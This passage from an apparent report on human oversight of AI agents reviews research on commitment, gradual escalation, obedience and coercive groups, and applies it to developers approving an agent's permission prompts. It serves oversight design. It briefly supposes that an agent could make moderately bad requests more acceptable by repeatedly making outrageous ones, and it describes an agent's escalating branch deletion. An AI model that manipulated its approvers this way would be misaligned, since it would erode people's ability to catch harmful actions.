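Dissonance theory became famous largely through a study of a flying-saucer group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that spacemen would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken, Stanley Schachter and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers. In their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the group had shown little interest in recruiting until the saucers failed to arrive. Martin then announced that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and the group eagerly began telling the press. For decades, writers cited the book as proof that failure deepens commitment.

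*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which the archive holding Festinger's papers had recently unsealed, and with UFO magazines of the time. The notes describe vigorous recruiting before the predicted flood. Martin's most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor, and his wife Lillian. Charles had sent out announcements of the flood that August, and the book said that apparently nobody had printed them. But the UFO magazine *Roundhouse* printed his letter in September and a sequel in October. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

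The notes also show how much the researchers shaped what they were observing. The believers' seemingly spontaneous renewed commitment was partly a response to a researcher's performance. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead told him about everything he had given up, saying "I've cut every bridge". Riecken went back inside and declared his faith restored. Martin brightened, started writing, and produced the message about the cancelled flood.

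The renewed faith didn't last either. The group dissolved, and Martin soon told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceship to pick her up. She later taught a new group of followers as Sister Thedra, and in 24 volumes of her later teachings she neither defended nor described the prophecy. Kelly adds that studies of other failed prophecies, including two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly found that enthusiasm and recruiting fell.

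Some of Kelly's conclusions go beyond the documents. He calls every major claim in the book false, yet he accepts that members held on to the revised message for a few days. The Laugheads never promoted the prophecy again, and he infers that they had lost faith in it, though he found no record that either of them formally recanted. Embarrassment could also explain their silence. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs interviewed in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks the focus on recruiting is narrow and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general. Kelly answers that such beliefs were common in their circle before and after, and that the book's argument concerned this particular prophecy.

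Defenders of dissonance theory reply that it never predicted that failed beliefs would always intensify or last forever, and that it rests on many experiments besides this one. Harmon-Jones also complains that a New Yorker article about the controversy left out criticisms from two experts, which is a fair complaint but doesn't affect the archival evidence. The theory doesn't depend on Martin's group, but her story can no longer serve as a model of how people react when something they endorsed turns out badly. It gives no good reason to expect that a developer will trust the agent more after learning that step 12 destroyed a colleague's work.

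### The likely size of the effect in an approver

The best available starting point is the correlation of 0.17 from 1984. It corresponds to agreement rising from 41.5% to 58.5%, which roughly doubles the odds of a yes. Suppose a developer would approve 90% of requests of a certain kind if each were the first of the day. Doubling those odds, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, raises approval to about 95%. Refusals then fall by about half, from ten in a hundred to five, which matters because the purpose of asking is to give the developer a chance to refuse.

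This figure is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it comes from requests for good causes under favourable conditions, and approving a shell command is not a charitable act. In the 1966 household study, agreeing without doing anything further had little clear effect. An approver's true figure after one earlier yes is therefore probably between 90% and 95%, and nearer to 90%. The experiments described here tested only one earlier request, so they cannot show whether the effects of eleven would add up or whether the first would produce the whole effect.

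Even if agreeing once doubled the odds of agreeing again, the upper limit of the effect, that would not explain how readily people approve single steps. Anthropic's users accept 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans. Doubling the odds would raise 61% to 76%, so most of the gap has other causes, including that most prompts concern harmless commands.

Payment might reduce the effect further, depending on what it is for. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each task the agent completes has an outside reason to approve requests, so both theories predict that approving one will change the reviewer's attitude less, although the bonus itself would encourage approvals. An hourly wage gives the reviewer a reason to read requests but not to approve any particular one, so a reviewer paid by the hour could still draw conclusions from their own answers.

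In theory, approvals that the person never chose should also create less pressure to approve the next step. If a classifier allowed the first eleven steps, or company policy required the developer to accept them, the developer has made no earlier decision to stay consistent with. But the 39-laboratory study tested the same idea about choice and found no difference. Until someone compares people who gave the earlier approvals with people who only inherited them, a company should not assume that giving step 12 to a new reviewer will remove much of the pressure to approve it, particularly if the reviewer can see that a colleague approved the first eleven.

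## Whether people overlook misconduct that grows gradually

The foot-in-the-door experiments mostly used two requests, sometimes as different as a petition about litter and a billboard about driving. Someone approving an agent's actions sees a longer series, in which each request looks much like the last. An experimenter can test whether gradual change itself makes people more lenient by showing one group requests that slowly get worse and another group only good requests, then giving both groups the same bad request.

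### Approving estimates of pennies in a jar

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) ran this comparison with people as approvers. In the first experiment, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the money in the jar, which, as far as they knew, another participant had made. To accept an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

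Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for those they rejected. The computer had a one-in-ten chance of checking each estimate, and approvers lost $5 if it checked one they had accepted that was off by more than 10%. Accepting an estimate of $14 for a jar that held $10 therefore earned 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents, a gain of about six cents. Gino and Bazerman wanted to imitate an auditor's position, with a financial reason to please the client but a heavy penalty if caught approving bad accounts.

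The jar always held about $10. The abrupt group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then estimates of about $14 for six more. For the gradual group, the estimates rose by some 40 cents a round from the second round and reached $14 in the eleventh. From then on, both groups judged the same estimates:

| Round | Approved by the gradual group | Approved by the abrupt group |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
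| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | 61% | 32% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |
| Average | 52% | 24% |

The averages are consistent with a moving reference point, but the results of individual rounds are harder to explain. Between rounds 11 and 12 the estimate fell by one cent, yet approvals more than doubled in the gradual group and rose from one person to nine in the abrupt group. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in the eleventh photograph. Approval in the abrupt group then drifted up to 37%, although the estimates that group saw had not been inflated gradually. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these people got used to the inflated figures or started to doubt their own first judgement.

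Someone who approves an estimate of $14 may be tolerating a lie or may have lost track of what $10 in pennies looks like. Nobody told the participants during the session whether they were right. The abrupt group had ten accurate examples to learn from, while the gradual group's estimates were already more than 10% too high by round 4.

The second experiment helps separate these explanations. Its 74 participants stopped approving after round 12 and estimated the next four jars themselves, earning money only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the rising figures had distorted people's sense of how much the jars held. But the distortion was too small to explain the approvals. Someone who thought a jar held $11.14 should have refused anything above about $12.25, and the gradual group had just accepted $14 in 43%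 of its decisions, compared with 12% in the abrupt group.

The paper's test of that difference is mistakenly based on 200 decisions, but 74 people deciding twice make 148. The published statistic, 24.1, comes from entering the two percentages as if they were counts out of 100. With the right numbers it is about 18, which is still very unlikely to arise by chance, so the mistake does not undermine the result.

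### The failed replication

A much larger problem is that a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper did not confirm the original findings. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in a note dated 25 February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who gathered and kept the data for their joint papers. He writes that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in an online atlas of replications, also lists one failed replication of the paper, probably the same one.

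Bazerman's note does not give the number of participants or their approval rates, so we can't tell whether the effect disappeared or only shrank. A decent replication would very likely detect a gap as large as the original 28 percentage points, but it could easily miss a true gap of three or four points. A gap that small could still matter to a company whose reviewers answer thousands of requests a day.

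Bazerman can't provide the original data to settle the matter. He says on the site that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had access to the raw files. The research-methods blog Data Colada has published what it called evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers, which do not include the jar study. According to The Atlantic, Harvard Business School's internal investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in those four papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing. The failed replication is reason enough to set the jar result aside, whether or not the allegations about the other papers are true.

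The experiment most like step-by-step approval failed to replicate, so it no longer supports the claim that people miss gradual misconduct. The failed replication doesn't show that people catch it either, and anyone designing an approval system should treat the question as open.

### Auditors and the coffee mugs

Auditors' job is to approve other people's conduct, so testing them might be more informative than testing students. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) began with the people auditors check. The participants were 65 Dutch controllers, the accountants in charge of a company's financial reporting, and 69 students on an American executive business course. Each played a controller with two year-end decisions to make.

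The minor decision was whether to give staff leftover coffee mugs and polo shirts as presents. The marketing department no longer wanted them, but company policy prohibited giving marketing items to employees. The serious decision was how much to set aside for repairs under a new product's ten-year warranty. The division had made $42 million before this expense and needed $40.5 million to meet its target, so it would miss the target if it set aside more than $1.5 million.

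Half the participants decided about the mugs first and half decided about the warranty first. If small breaches lead to large ones, people who had already given away the mugs should have been readier to understate the expense. Rose and colleagues asked what most controllers would do, because people are reluctant to admit to misconduct of their own. Answers ran from −3 (record $1.5 million or less, and meet the target) to +3 (record $2 million or more). Among the 94 participants who were willing to give the items away, the averages were:

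| Chief financial officer in the story | Mugs first | Warranty first |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and relaxed about targets | −1.11 | −0.78 |
| Harsh and aggressive about targets | +0.67 | −0.92 |

Under the kind boss, the order made no significant difference. Under the harsh one, people who had already broken the small rule expected less misreporting, which is the opposite of a slippery slope. This result is surprising, and the design leaves some room to doubt it. Rose and colleagues dropped everyone who obeyed the rule about mugs, but half of the participants made that choice after the warranty question, which could have influenced it. The selection problem may therefore affect this experiment too, because the people counted in the two columns may have differed in more than the order of their decisions.

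In the second experiment, auditors assessed the risk of fraud in the same scenario. They saw more risk under the harsh boss, but whether the controller had already broken the small rule did not affect their assessments.

This experiment does not show whether auditors overlook gradual misconduct, such as a client's accounts becoming slightly more flattering every year. The auditors read about one trivial breach next to an unrelated and much more serious decision, rather than approving a series of steps that grew worse. Ignoring the mugs may even have been sound judgement, because an earlier breach had not made the executives more likely to misreport.

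The nearest parallel in AI oversight is an agent that saves a file in the wrong folder and an hour later asks to delete a database. The misplaced file should make the approver more suspicious only if small breaches by agents predict serious ones, and a study of controllers can't show whether they do.

### When people's own conduct escalates

There are more experiments on people who cheat than on people who approve others' cheating. The experiments on cheaters are less direct evidence about approvers, but an approver who gains from saying yes and half knows that the request is improper is in a similar position to a cheater. The results of these experiments also seem, at first, to contradict each other.

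In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) gave participants a series of chances to cheat for money. For some, the reward for cheating or the number of opportunities rose in stages, and for others it jumped. Everyone faced the same temptation in the last stage, and those who had reached it gradually cheated more. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, quotes the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who said that it starts with taking a few hundred or a few thousand and then "you get comfortable with that". His account is weaker evidence than the experiment, because he had every reason to describe his crimes as something that crept up on him.

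Just before that stage, the participants answered questions about how much they were excusing their own behavior. The gradual group made more excuses, and people who made more excuses cheated more. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the reasoning people use to suspend their own standards for a while. It closely resembles the self-justification that McCauley and Moskalenko see in recruits to terrorism. But the researchers measured the excuses and did not assign them at random, so people may have made excuses because they had already decided to cheat.

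*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with the opposite result. Participants bid against each other and could bribe a public official. As PsyPost describes the game, some could invite the official on a private holiday, which gave them the advantage in all later rounds. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and add the holiday later. Both routes cost the same in total. People were much more likely to commit the severe bribery when they could do it in one step than when they could build up to it.

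The two results are compatible because the gradual paths differ. In Welsh's experiments, the experimenter raised the temptation whatever the participant did, so even someone who had been honest throughout reached the last stage and could cheat there. In the bribery game, a briber on the gradual route had to choose to do something corrupt twice, first with the banquet and then with the holiday. If 60% of people would accept each of two such offers, only 36% would accept both. The banquet may also have made some bribers stop and think about where this was leading. Köbis and colleagues ruled out the size of the payoffs as an explanation, and participants' opinions of the acts did not explain the difference either.

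An agent's requests can follow either pattern. In the branch cleanup, the developer could not have reached the mass deletion at step 12 without first approving the script at step 8, so refusing an earlier step would have stopped or at least diverted the job. Each small step is also a chance to refuse, an advantage that the slippery-slope metaphor obscures. At Anthropic's figure of 97% approval per prompt, and assuming for simplicity that the answers are independent, twelve prompts in a row would go through without a refusal about 69% of the time, close to the 61% of plans that users accept. But a refusal helps only if it comes at the right step, and turning down step 3 because the command looked untidy would not have protected anyone's work.

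People can also become more dishonest while the temptation stays the same. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, asked 36 students which side of a diagonally divided box held more of its 20 dots, showing the box for one second on each trial. In the paid round, students earned half a cent for every "left" and five cents for every "right", whether or not they were correct. A student would have earned about $2.35 by answering all 100 trials honestly and $5 by always answering "right".

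The students answered "right" on 9% of the trials with more dots on the left in an unpaid practice round, and on 51% when money was at stake. By the end, 19 of the 36 had switched to what Reeck and Ariely call continuous cheating, in which every answer is the profitable one. One student switched by the third trial and another only at the 89th. After the switch, these students' average time on trials with more dots on the left fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds, which Reeck and Ariely take as a sign that they had stopped considering the correct answer at all.

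That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. To count as a continuous cheat, a student had to give the profitable answer on the last tenth of the trials with more dots on the left, or about five trials, and on any other trials in between. Someone who cheated on a random 80% of trials would pass the five-trial part by luck about a third of the time. People also get faster at any repetitive task, so practice may explain some of the time saved. Even so, the pattern is a familiar one, since people do press "yes" without reading. Approvers may sometimes stop making decisions altogether, which would look very different from lowering their standards a little with each request.

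Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed other researchers' published data and found that gradual change made the move to continuous cheating more likely. This supports Welsh's result, but it is not a new experiment. In another of their own experiments, making people's self-interested choices more obvious to them reduced the number who moved to continuous cheating.

Reeck and Ariely also describe a 2016 brain-imaging study by Garrett and colleagues, in which people's lies grew larger over a series of opportunities, even though the opportunities came in random order. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined over the series, which would fit the idea that dishonesty stops feeling bad with repetition. But dishonesty does not always escalate. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave people 20 rounds in which they could deceive someone. Dishonesty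 escalated when pay did not accumulate from round to round. When pay did accumulate, dishonesty escalated only among people who were dissatisfied with their earnings. Since escalation depended on how people were paid, repetition alone is not enough to cause it.

### When bad cases become rare or common

People's standards can also shift when the mix of cases they see changes, even without a series of worsening steps. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people hundreds of dots in colours from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, blue dots gradually became rare, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

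The researchers found the same shift in judgements of threatening faces and of proposals for scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became scarce, participants started to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved before. The shift persisted even when people were warned about it or paid to stay consistent.

This shift is reassuring for most worries about approval. If an agent improves and its dangerous requests become rare, the approver should become stricter about the doubtful ones that remain. The drawback would be needless refusals and the annoyance that leads people to turn prompts off. But when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people's idea of blue narrowed. By analogy, an approver whose agent makes bad requests more and more often might come to object only to the worst, even if the requests don't gradually become more severe.

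Unlike the earlier model's moving reference point, this standard depends on everything the approver sees, including the requests they refuse. An agent could therefore make its moderately bad requests more acceptable by repeatedly making outrageous ones, even if the approver refuses those. The low-end and high-end cameras in the experiment Volokh describes worked in a similar way.

Later experiments found limits to the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) told some participants after each answer whether they had been right. With feedback, the shift reversed, and people became less likely to call a doubtful item a target when targets were rare. This agrees with older research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays, which found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Range-frequency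 effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, Levari (2022) argues that people judge an item partly by its rank among the others they have seen, and shows that the shift can disappear when the set of items changes.

Approvers of AI actions get feedback of an awkward kind. Some damage, such as a colleague's lost branch, comes to light late, and a refused command never reveals whether it would have done harm. It is hard to say which of the two laboratory patterns should apply to them. (How many dangerous commands approvers actually miss is a question for a later section.)

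### The Challenger launch reviews

The field case closest to step-by-step approval lasted more than four years and ended on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven astronauts. It broke apart because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal those joints.

NASA held a flight readiness review before every shuttle flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had to certify them as safe to fly. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then examined the case, followed by more senior officials. Each review concerned one flight, much as each permission prompt concerns one command.

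The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) reconstructed these reviews in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They investigated, calculated that the ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and certified the next flight. When erosion reappeared, it no longer surprised the engineers, and they could compare it with damage they had already analysed and accepted. In January 1985, after a cold spell in Florida, gas got past a primary ring. On a flight that April, a primary ring failed to seal and the gas damaged the backup too. Marshall then imposed a formal launch constraint because of the joint, but waived it for successive flights.

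Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People in an organization notice a departure from what they expected, find a reason to treat it as an acceptable risk, and then use it as the baseline for judging the next one. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In her view, the standard shifted through the reviews themselves. In the earlier model's terms, "no damage" was the original instruction, and the reviewers were comparing each flight with the last one they had approved.

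The reviewers learned something from each safe return, but less than it may have seemed. Challenger's last mission was the shuttle program's 25th. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance that the first 24 all returned safely. The reviewers therefore could not tell from those 24 flights whether the shuttle was safe or very dangerous, just as a developer cannot tell from two dozen harmless commands whether an agent is safe to trust.

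The main objection to Vaughan's account is that the people who knew most about the joint did not regard the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and kill people. On the evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Managers at Marshall challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and reversed the recommendation. On this reading, some reviewers still saw the danger clearly, but people with more authority and a schedule to keep overruled them.

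Vaughan answers that the engineers had themselves certified the earlier flights, knowing about the damage, and that this history shaped the argument on the night before the launch. Marshall's managers asked for the numerical evidence that reviews had always required. The engineers strongly suspected that cold weather was a danger, but they had only patchy data. They were also contradicting a position that their own company had defended in repeated reviews.

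The objection is right about that evening, when people clearly noticed the risk. Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before it, when engineers who were neither corrupt nor careless approved damage they would have refused to accept in 1981. But this is a single case, and people examined it so closely because it ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other unexpected results over 24 successful flights, and most of them did no harm. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam striking the vehicle at launch much as it had accepted O-ring damage. This is a second example of the pattern, but not an entirely independent one, since Vaughan worked with the investigators and they used her ideas.

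## How refusal becomes costly and outside views disappear

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers saw the danger and argued against flying, but their managers overruled them. People can allow a step they know is bad because the consequences of refusing are too severe for them. They can also allow a bad step because the person or fact that would have alerted them is missing. These two problems need different remedies, though accounts of cults and obedience often treat them as one process.

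Suppose an AI asks to delete some branches, and the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this will do $500 of damage, an expected loss of $100. If refusing costs $10 in lost time, the developer should refuse. But if each earlier approval has made refusing harder, and it now costs $150, the developer may approve while still believing the deletion is dangerous. Now suppose refusing still costs $10, but the colleague who would have mentioned that other people use those branches has changed teams. Without that information, the developer puts the risk at one in a hundred, an expected loss of $5, and approves without worrying. Lowering the cost of refusal would help in the first case, but in the second the developer needs to hear from the colleague.

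### Thirty switches

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the most famous experiments on refusal, starting at Yale University in 1961. Each participant played a "teacher" who read memory questions to a "learner", usually an actor strapped into a chair in another room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a machine that seemed to give the learner electric shocks but did not. The machine in Milgram (1963) had 30 switches, marked in 15-volt steps up to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock".

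The experimenter had four set replies for a teacher who hesitated, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session was supposed to end early only if the teacher still refused after the fourth. Refusing therefore meant holding out through four rounds of pressure, and sometimes many more, while giving a shock took one press. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) reports that the experimenter told one woman to go on 26 times.

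In the best-known version, 65% of participants pressed every switch. But Milgram ran 23 versions, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which pressing every switch meant obeying the experimenter. Of 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts, so more than half refused at some point. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) accepts that the situation influenced people, but argues that selective reporting turned the results into an unduly bleak verdict on human nature. The rates varied enormously:

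| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The participant reads the questions and someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The learner is in another room but audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
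| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Haslam and colleagues found eight factors that independently predicted who went to the end. Four concerned the experimenter: whether he gave firm directions, whether his directions were consistent, whether he was a scientist or apparently another participant, and how far he was from the teacher. Three concerned the learner: how near he was, whether the teacher knew him, and whether the teacher shocked him directly. The eighth was the presence of fellow teachers who refused. Surprisingly, other things equal, people obeyed an apparent fellow participant more than a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this came from overlap between the factors.

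Several of these factors occur in only one version, so the analysis can't separate the effect of friendship, for example, from that of anything else unusual about the sessions with friends. The evidence on distance is stronger. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), a recent Polish experiment also found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was close and less when the learner was close.

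Another doubt is whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram reported that 80.1% later said they had fully or probably believed it. Critics replied that many must have assumed Yale would never let anyone be seriously harmed. Russell answers that a teacher who only suspected a hoax was still risking the learner's safety. An approver takes a similar risk by assuming that an agent's maker would have blocked anything really dangerous.

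The two fellow teachers who refused were actors. By defying the experimenter first, they may have made it less awkward for the participant to refuse, and they may also have swayed the participant by supplying an outside opinion that the shocks were wrong. The result doesn't show how much each effect mattered. A weaker version of the test, in a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, had much less effect. A single fellow teacher stopped at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to leave. About 63% of participants still continued past 150 volts, compared with 70% of those who had seen nobody refuse, a difference that could easily be chance.

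### The learner's demand at 150 volts

Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight versions of Milgram's obedience experiment looked at when people refused to continue. It found that refusals were most common at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be released. The learner's later cries of pain grew steadily worse but produced no similar rise in refusals.

*Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception* (Künstler, 2024) gives figures for the best-known version of Milgram's experiment. Of the 40 participants, one stopped before 150 volts and six stopped at 150 volts, when the learner demanded to be released. Of the remaining 33, seven stopped during the last 20 switches and 26 went to the end. The chance of refusing was therefore about 15% at the learner's demand and averaged about 1% at each switch after it.

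This is hard to explain by the size of the steps alone. The 150-volt switch was 15 volts above the one before it, like every other switch. The difference was that the learner had withdrawn his consent.

Künstler's argument may explain why the learner's demand to leave at 150 volts mattered. A teacher who stops because the shocks are wrong also concedes that the earlier shocks were wrong. The learner's demand lets the teacher avoid this by saying that the man had not asked to leave until now. Anyone who continues past 150 volts has lost this excuse and has more shocks to defend. But selection could produce the same pattern, since the people most likely to refuse may have left at 150 volts, and Milgram's records are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

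The agent's move to the shared server at step 6 of the branch cleanup was the nearest equivalent to the learner's demand. Like the demand, it was a change in kind, but nobody protested when it happened.

Most of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts went on to the end, so Burger stopped his replication there to spare people the worst of the stress. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, which is not a significant difference. According to SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, 90% of the 80 participants in a Polish study pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts.

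But not all of these figures are comparable. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) describe a version without the learner's demand for release, which had stopped the most people in Milgram's experiments. In one group, 90% reached 150 volts without facing that demand. The other group first spent eight minutes teaching the learner, and 77.5% reached 150 volts. With 40 people in each group, that gap could be chance, although those who had taught the learner did need more prodding.

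### Whether the small steps caused the obedience

In 1981 Stephen Gilbert suggested that the gradual series of switches might itself explain the obedience. The first shock, at 15 volts, does little more than signal a wrong answer, and each later shock is only slightly stronger than the last. On this account, the teacher faces a series of foot-in-the-door requests like those described earlier, but with 30 steps instead of two.

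The obvious test is to ask some people to give a strong shock straight away. It would also help show whether each agreement makes the next refusal harder, because someone who starts at 150 volts has no earlier shocks to justify.

Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb published a test of Gilbert's idea in 2016, but Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, wrote that it had still not been demonstrated empirically. Grzyb and Doliński (2020), in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*, tested it in two more studies. In 2025 they still listed it as one of several competing explanations, so it remains plausible but unproven. Because researchers now stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons, such tests can't cover the upper two-thirds of Milgram's scale.

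Milgram's results show that small steps alone were not enough to get most people to the last switch. All the versions in the table used the same 30 switches, yet between 2.5% and 92.5% of participants reached the last one. When people chose the level themselves, they could have climbed in the same small steps, but only one in forty reached the last switch. Small steps may have made it easier for the experimenter to push people upwards, but none of Milgram's versions started at a high level, so his data can't show how much the small steps contributed.

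### How much depends on avoiding a confrontation

Künstler compared versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to clash openly with the experimenter in order to stop. Grzyb and Dolinski report that when stopping required a clash, an average of 54.61% of participants completed the experiment, compared with 11.25% when it did not. Milgram had noticed that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". On this reading, many of them wanted to stop but could not bring themselves to confront the experimenter.

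The gap is large, but avoiding a confrontation probably doesn't account for all of it, because the versions that made stopping easy tended to differ in other ways too. Participants who chose the shock level themselves could stay at 15 volts without offending anyone, but nobody had told them to go higher either. Completion also varied widely among versions where stopping meant defying the experimenter in person. It was 30% when participants had to hold the learner's hand down and 92.5% when someone else pressed the switches. In another version, the experimenter left recorded instructions and a telephone number instead of staying in the room, and 15 of 40 participants still went to the end.

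The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam reject the idea that embarrassment trapped people into obeying. They argue that obedient participants were "engaged followers", who carried on because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. If so, these participants could have gone to the end even if refusing had been easy. But Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, found no significant difference in obedience when they presented the study as marketing research instead of science. Many participants also showed obvious distress, which is hard to reconcile with willing support.

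Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, propose that participants wanted to avoid both hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter. This fits the effects of distance, since a person nearby is harder to hurt or disappoint. It also allows confrontation to be only part of the explanation, which is about as much as Künstler's comparison supports.

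Making it riskier to say yes may not lead more people to refuse. In their 2017 study, Grzyb and Doliński told half of their 40 participants that they would later swap places with the learner, who could then shock them for their own mistakes. Of those 20, 18 pressed all ten switches, compared with 17 of the 20 in the ordinary version. The groups were small, but there was no sign that expecting to swap places made people more careful.

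Milgram's experiments show that refusing can be hard from the start. They show less about how refusing gets harder each time a person agrees, because an hour in a laboratory leaves little time for that to happen. Some organizations have deliberately made refusal harder in this way over months or years.

### NXIVM and the use of "collateral"

Keith Raniere and Nancy Salzman founded NXIVM near Albany, New York, in 1998. It sold courses in self-improvement, and many of its students spent years taking them, teaching them and recruiting others. In 2015 a secret group called DOS began to form inside it. The court records from Raniere's prosecution describe the main steps for a typical recruit:

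1. A woman she trusted invited her to hear about a secret group that would change her life. Before learning more, she had to hand over "collateral", such as naked photographs or a letter accusing a relative of something shameful.
2. Once she had done so, the recruiter described a women-only society of "masters" and "slaves". Joining meant a promise of obedience and more collateral.
3. As a member, she ran errands for her master, asked permission to eat, and answered messages at any hour. She regularly had to add to her collateral.
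4. In many cases, other members held her down and branded her near the hip. They told her that the symbol stood for the elements, when it in fact contained Raniere's initials.
5. Masters told some of the women to seduce Raniere or have sex with him.

Most recruits did not know when they joined that Raniere headed the group. He received much of the collateral. Police in Mexico arrested him in March 2018, a jury in Brooklyn convicted him of sex trafficking and other crimes in June 2019, and a judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison in October 2020.

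Collateral makes refusal riskier even when a person's beliefs don't change. A woman who had handed over one photograph risked having it exposed if she left. Six months later, having handed over more, she had far more to lose, even if her opinion of the group had not improved. The threat could keep her there without anyone carrying it out, so the fact that she stayed was poor evidence that she approved of the group.

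The recruits had still agreed to the first step, and the collateral was part of the appeal. Recruiters presented it as proof of seriousness, and a woman who expected to keep her promise had no reason to think anyone would ever use it. But she couldn't judge the promise itself, because the group concealed who ran it and what it would later ask of her. NXIVM therefore used both mechanisms, making refusal more harmful to recruits while hiding the facts that would have led them to refuse.

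Sarah Edmondson's departure from NXIVM shows both effects. She had been a member for twelve years and ran its Vancouver centre when a close friend, Salzman's daughter Lauren, recruited her into DOS in early 2017. Other members branded her that March. She had already given collateral, and she stood to lose her income and most of her friends if she left. But her husband was outside DOS, and another senior member who had turned against Raniere was talking to them both. She still had as much to lose, but she had learned enough to decide to leave, and did so within months. She let The New York Times photograph her scar for an article that October.

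### Peoples Temple and the move to Guyana

Jim Jones had led his church, Peoples Temple, for more than twenty years before the deaths at Jonestown. A 1979 staff report to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs reconstructed the events that led to the deaths, and scholars have since studied the Temple's papers and tapes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-1950s | Jones founds a racially integrated church in Indianapolis |
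| 1965 | He moves it to rural northern California, and over a hundred followers go with him |
| Early 1970s | Members hand over wages and property, and some sign blank pages or false confessions that the Temple keeps |
| 1974 | A small group starts clearing jungle in Guyana for a farm |
| Around 1976 | Jones lets his inner circle drink wine, tells them it contains poison, and then says he was testing their loyalty |
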